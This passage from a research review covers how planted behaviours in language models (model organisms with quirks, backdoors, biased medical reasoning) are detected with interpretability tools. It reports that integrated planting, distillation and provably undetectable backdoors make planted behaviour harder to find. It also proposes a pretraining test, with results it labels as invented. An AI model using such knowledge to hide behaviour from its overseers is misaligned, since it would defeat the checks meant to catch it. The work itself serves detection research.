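Even if planted skills are easy to detect, a detector that misses one is unlikely to find fainter natural transitions. Yan and colleagues' results qualify this argument, since a planted skill that is easy to detect with one method may be hard to detect with another.

More realistic models aren't always harder to examine. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 versions of a small OLMo 2 model, each trained to have one of three harmless quirks. They used the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations directly into tokens. It worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with a model's general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of the model's conversation. Training that damaged a model may also have made its quirk harder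 to read, but correlations across only 19 models and three quirks don't establish the cause.

A low dose can also make a planted skill much harder to find than a natural one. Şahin and colleagues found that copying could predict the next token at 31.7% of positions in ordinary text. If learning to copy lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats at these positions, the average loss falls by 0.032 nats. That is about 160 times the drop from a planted skill that lowers the loss by 2 nats on 0.01% of the tokens. With the batch noise assumed earlier, a detector would need to average about 4 steps on each side of the change to see the natural skill, and about 110,000 to see the planted one.

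Lowering the dose shrinks the signal but does not make the text more natural. A trigger made of rare symbols is easy to spot in the data however low the dose, so the experimenter has to control both the dose and how unusual the text is.

In theory, planted behaviour can be almost impossible to detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some networks, the person who trains them can add a backdoor that leaves them almost statistically identical to honestly trained ones. Even a detector with access to every weight and unlimited computing power could tell the two apart only slightly better than by guessing.

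The proof covers a restricted class of feedforward networks, which excludes ordinary language models, and the backdoor doesn't come from the training data. Khilar notes that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, and that behaviour taught through data may be easier to recover. The result therefore shows that planted behaviour isn't always detectable, but it doesn't show how to build an undetectable planted skill.

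### From finished models to training runs

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuned models that researchers examined after training, so it shows whether a trace existed at the end but not when it appeared. No published study appears to have tested whether a detector dates planted transitions more accurately than natural ones during pretraining.

The finding about unusual tokens carries over best, because Bordt and Pawelczyk's pretraining run ranked canaries in the same order as an earlier fine-tuning study. The problem of knowing the test in advance also carries over, because it depends on what the designer knows rather than how the model trains.

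The effect of a narrow topic is less certain. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, so the activation differences included everything learned in between. GPT-5 still identified the planted facts about as well, so other learning doesn't necessarily hide a narrow topic. But the narrow training came last and on its own, whereas in pretraining the model learns from planted and natural text at the same time. Installing a skill by another method, such as distillation from a second model, might also change the trace.

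Little is known about how a separate mechanism affects timing. Lasnier and colleagues found that language triggers share some attention heads with natural language processing, but they studied only finished models. Sharing can also mislead a detector. In Howe's trap language, a head that had formed for another purpose set off false alarms.

Fine-tuning studies are least informative about the effect of a sudden change of data, because nearly every fine-tuned model has gone through one. Such a change may be the most serious problem for timing when a model acquires a skill. In a study of the finished model, any readable trace of the planted text would count as a correct detection, even if the trace appeared right after insertion, when treating it as a sign of acquisition would have been a false alarm. In a related effect, Bordt and Pawelczyk's watermarks were easier to detect when they were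 added late in training. A signal that fades with time since exposure is strongest just after the data arrives, when the model may have learned very little of the skill.

An experimenter could test this directly by planting the same copying task in several forms, such as random strings, ordinary words in random order and ordinary sentences, and measuring the detector's timing error for each. If the alarms track acquisition in every form, unusual tokens are unlikely to explain the detector's success. The experimenter would also have to keep the signal the same size across forms. In the earlier example, ordinary sentences would need about four times the dose that random strings need for the average loss to fall by the same amount when the model learns to copy.

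## How the method of planting changes what detectors find

How researchers plant a behaviour can greatly change how easily a tool finds it, even when the resulting models show the behaviour equally often. The evidence so far comes from finished model organisms. If the same holds in pretraining, a detector's score on one kind of plant is a poor guide to its score on another.

### One behaviour, seven ways to plant it

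In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. All were versions of OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters.

They used three kinds of training data. Transcripts are example conversations that the model learns to imitate. Documents are articles, advertisements and similar texts that include the quirk. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one with the quirk and one without. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the response with the quirk more probable relative to the other. For each kind, they trained one version on the quirk data alone and another with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

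Those six methods add the quirk to a finished model. In the seventh, integrated planting, the team repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2's own training, with the quirk in 1.2% to 2.4% of the stage's about 378,000 preference pairs. The model learned the quirk along with everything else it learned in that stage.

A quirk may be easier to detect simply because the model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore matched the models on expression rate, the share of responses to prompts on the relevant topic that show the quirk. They adjusted each method's learning rate and amount of data until the rates roughly agreed, then checked the rates on 435 new prompts. With few exceptions, they were within 6 percentage points of the integrated model's. The team also confirmed that the quirk rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and that another language model could not guess it from ordinary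 responses. It could guess the quirk of the submarine models trained on documents, so the main results exclude those models.

Models matched on final behaviour can still differ greatly in how much planted data they saw and how long they trained. The OLMo model that learned the cake beliefs from documents alone needed 960 of them, or 60 training steps. To reach the same behaviour, the integrated model trained for nearly 3,000 steps at a quarter of the learning rate and saw about 9,000 planted pairs.

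### How much the results varied

Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens, among other tools, to the difference between each model's activations and those of the checkpoint from before the DPO stage. The score is the total probability of quirk-related tokens among the top 100, averaged over positions in the text. These are the OLMo models with the submarine quirk, each at its best layer:

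| Method | Expression rate | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The scores differ by a factor of 20, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. But this order doesn't hold for other quirks. For the cake beliefs, documents give the highest score (0.024) and transcripts score below 0.001. The order also sometimes changes between OLMo and Gemma.

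The most consistent finding was that integrated planting made quirks hard to find. Two other tools gave integrated models the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for every quirk on both architectures. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other adds the activation difference back into the model as it writes. As an exception, the integrated model scored highest for Italian food with the logit lens, but Szablewski and colleagues put the scores from that layer at or below the noise level.

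Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that even a little ordinary text weakens the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning. Matching may explain part of the difference, because the earlier experiment did not correct for weaker learning in the mixed models.

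The source of the planted text also affected detection. Most of the submarine models learned from existing responses that a language model had rewritten to mention submarines. Unexpectedly, the quirk was generally harder to find at a similar expression rate when the team used entirely synthetic prompts and responses instead. They did not identify which feature of the data was responsible, but the result suggests that rewritten natural text is not always less conspicuous than synthetic text.

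Chance seems to explain little of the variation. Shuffling the cake models' training data twice changed the scores much less than changing the method did. However, most tools did poorly at finding the cake beliefs in every version, which left little room for scores to vary. The repeated runs also started from the same trained model.

### Passing a quirk from one model to another

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's responses. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 students, each paired with a teacher of the other architecture, because models that share a starting point can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. They matched nearly every student's expression rate to its teacher's. The table shows how often an investigator who did not know the quirk identified it from the activation oracle's descriptions.

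| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success |
|---|---|
| Directly, by any of the seven methods | 41.1% |
| Directly, by integrated planting | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

A student of a DPO teacher was thus at least as hard to read as an integrated model, and training the student took far less compute. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirk data written for fine-tuning has an unnatural style, which the student is not exposed to because it trains only on its teacher's normal writing. Dilution could also contribute, because the students trained on all of the teacher's responses to relevant prompts, and in the Italian food family only about one in eight of those responses showed the preference.

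Distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Some teachers were prompted to show the quirk rather than trained to, and the activation oracle often worked well on their students. Those teachers also showed the quirk on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, which confounds the comparison with trained teachers.

### What planting does to the rest of the model

An expression rate does not show whether the training damaged the model in other ways. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), Tan and colleagues warn that a planted model may become less coherent and less capable, and so a worse stand-in for the models it is supposed to represent. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang and colleagues turn this concern into three criteria, each judged against the original model.

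| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | Its rate on prompts with the trigger, and on matched prompts without it |
| General abilities remain | Scores on a knowledge test (MMLU) and a conversation test (MT-Bench) |
| Outputs look natural | How often a judge can tell the model's mathematical reasoning from the original's, and how many tokens decoded from the activation difference relate to the plant |

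They applied these measures to 80 of the *Pando* models with planted decision rules. The models' average conversation score was 6.4, compared with 7.5 for the original model. A judge could identify their reasoning about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with DPO, the conversation score rose to about 7.1 and the judge's accuracy fell to about 55%. Mixing in web text had not protected the released models, as three versions trained that way scored only 4.6 to 4.7 for conversation.

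The models from *The Model Organism Lottery* were damaged to different degrees even though their expression rates matched. The original OLMo model scored 5.3 for conversation and integrated models scored 5.2 to 5.6, but models trained on transcripts mixed with unrelated data scored 3.8 to 4.2. A tool that does better on one of these models than another may be responding to the damage.

To limit such damage, Wang and colleagues average the planted model's weights with the original's:

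*W* = (1 − *q*) · *W*_original + *q* · *W*_planted.

This is the original model at *q* = 0 and the planted model at *q* = 1. A weight that is 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the planted model becomes 0.58 at *q* = 0.8.

They tested this on Llama models with 8 billion parameters that had learned biased medical reasoning, such as choosing aggressive treatment whenever a patient is young. In one model with this age bias, moving to *q* = 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, at roughly three in four. At 0.6 and below, the rate fell under the 60% they required. Over the range they tested, accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

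The average benefit of merging was small, because models planted with DPO had lost little. For the age bias, merging raised a combined score for abilities and naturalness from 0.958 to 0.970, where 1 means indistinguishable from the original. The behaviour often didn't survive merging, and only 58 of 315 merged models passed the team's thresholds, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models. A merged model also isn't a point on any training run, so it has no acquisition step and can't provide a planted run for testing a stage detector.

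### Harder to find, or easier?

The two studies seem to disagree. Integrated planting, which disturbs a model little, often made quirks harder to find, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the logit lens worked better on models closer to the original. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but only when the lens was applied to the planted model alone. With an earlier checkpoint for comparison, the correlation was 0.16. Activation oracles showed no positive link with or without the checkpoint.

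The submarine models show how both findings can hold. Szablewski and colleagues found that the integrated model had the lowest logit-lens score when they applied the tool to the difference from the earlier checkpoint, but the highest, 0.0008, when they applied it to each model alone. The transcript models then had the lowest scores, about 0.0002. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint isolates what training changed, and heavy-handed training leaves a large, concentrated change. Without the subtraction, the score may depend more on how well the model's activations translate into words, and damage to the model could impair that translation.

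This explanation is plausible but untested, and the scores behind it are tiny. Szablewski and colleagues put the submarine models' logit-lens readings, taken on their own, at or below the noise level. Wang and colleagues' judge also counted the tokens "rail" and "defenders" as related to submarines. If the untouched OLMo model scores about as high, models close to it would score well even if the tool had found no quirk.

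The correlation also comes mostly from the contrast between DPO and imitation of transcripts or documents. Within a quirk family, a randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of beating an imitation-trained model on general knowledge and a 96% chance on logit-lens score, so any other difference between the methods could explain the correlation.

Wang and colleagues' retrained *Pando* models give somewhat better evidence, because each rule serves as its own control. Models that regained more knowledge and conversational ability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. Before retraining, a simple comparison across models had been misleading because some rules were easier than others, which made them both easier to guess and less damaging to learn. Even a baseline given only ten of a model's decisions, with no access to its internals, appeared to work better on more capable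 models. This apparent advantage disappeared once the team accounted for the difficulty of the rules.

In the medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Another tool that translates activations into tokens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (rank correlation 0.49) but less about the gender bias in models with better conversation scores (−0.40). Realistic plants do not seem to be consistently harder or easier to detect. Merging could help identify the cause, since varying *q* between 0.8 and 1 changes how close a model is to the original but hardly changes its behaviour.

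### A graded test for pretraining

Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks planted earlier in training to be harder to detect, because the signal spreads further through everything else the model learns. They did not test this, and no published study appears to have compared planting methods in pretraining while keeping the behaviour the same. The design below is an inference from the fine-tuning evidence.

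The planted skill is to repeat a three-item list after a cue, moving the first item to the end, so "pears, plums, figs" becomes "plums, figs, pears". The experimenter plants this skill at four levels of separability, changing one thing at a time.

| Level | Planted text | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Own vocabulary | Bare lists of invented symbols, with an invented symbol as the cue | |
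| Shared vocabulary | Bare lists of ordinary words, with "in rotation" as the cue | Tokens |
| Rewritten documents | Web pages that contain a list, edited to repeat it in the new order after the cue | Surrounding text |
| Gradual introduction | The same pages, with their share rising from zero over 5,000 steps | Timing |

The submarine result suggests that this order may be wrong. Before training, the experimenter should measure how well a simple classifier can tell each kind of planted text from the natural mixture. Just before insertion, they should also measure the model's loss on that text.

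Pilot runs are then used to set the dose at each level so that all the models finish in the same accuracy range on new lists, for example 75% to 85%. A target near 100% would be worse because two models can both reach it after very different amounts of surplus training. Every model should also be evaluated on the same test with ordinary words. If the model with its own vocabulary fails that test, it has learned a narrower skill, which could explain any difference in detection. Each model's general benchmark scores and loss on natural text should differ from the twin's by no more than two runs of the twin differ from each other.

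Five independently initialised runs provide the starting checkpoints. Each checkpoint branches into four planted runs, four sham insertions with the repeated items in random order, and a twin, making 45 continuations in total. The experimenter fixes the detector's settings beforehand and runs it without access to the twin, because ordinary pretraining has no twin. The detector can still compare a checkpoint with earlier ones from the same run, but the differences between them include everything else the model has learned in between.

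Equal final accuracy doesn't mean equal timing, so each alarm has to be compared with the acquisition step of its own run. These invented results, in median steps after insertion, show two clear outcomes:

| Level | Acquisition | Alarm from detector A | Alarm from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vocabulary | 2,000 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Shared vocabulary | 2,600 | 400 | 2,300 |
| Rewritten documents | 3,500 | None | 3,200 |
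| Gradual introduction | 6,000 | None | 5,600 |

Detector A relies on artefacts of the planting. It raises alarms when conspicuous planted text arrives and stops once the text blends in, even though the models learn the rule equally well in both cases. It should also raise alarms in the first two kinds of sham run. Detector B's alarms track when the models learn the rule, however conspicuous the text is, and it should stay silent in the sham runs.

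A detector could also raise its alarms close to acquisition at the first two levels but miss the transitions at the other two. It might depend on an artefact that appears only as the model learns, such as a separate mechanism for the invented symbols, or it might not be sensitive enough to detect the weaker signal. Repeating the rewritten-document runs at several higher doses would help distinguish these explanations. If the detector still misses the transition when the drop in average loss is as large as at the first level, a weak signal is unlikely to be the reason.

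If the detector misses only at the last level, the experimenter needs a different check, because introducing the data gradually may make the model learn gradually, leaving no sharp transition to find. The experimenter should measure how many steps accuracy takes to climb from 10% to 70% at each level, and count the miss against the detector only if the climb is about as steep as in the runs where the detector succeeded.
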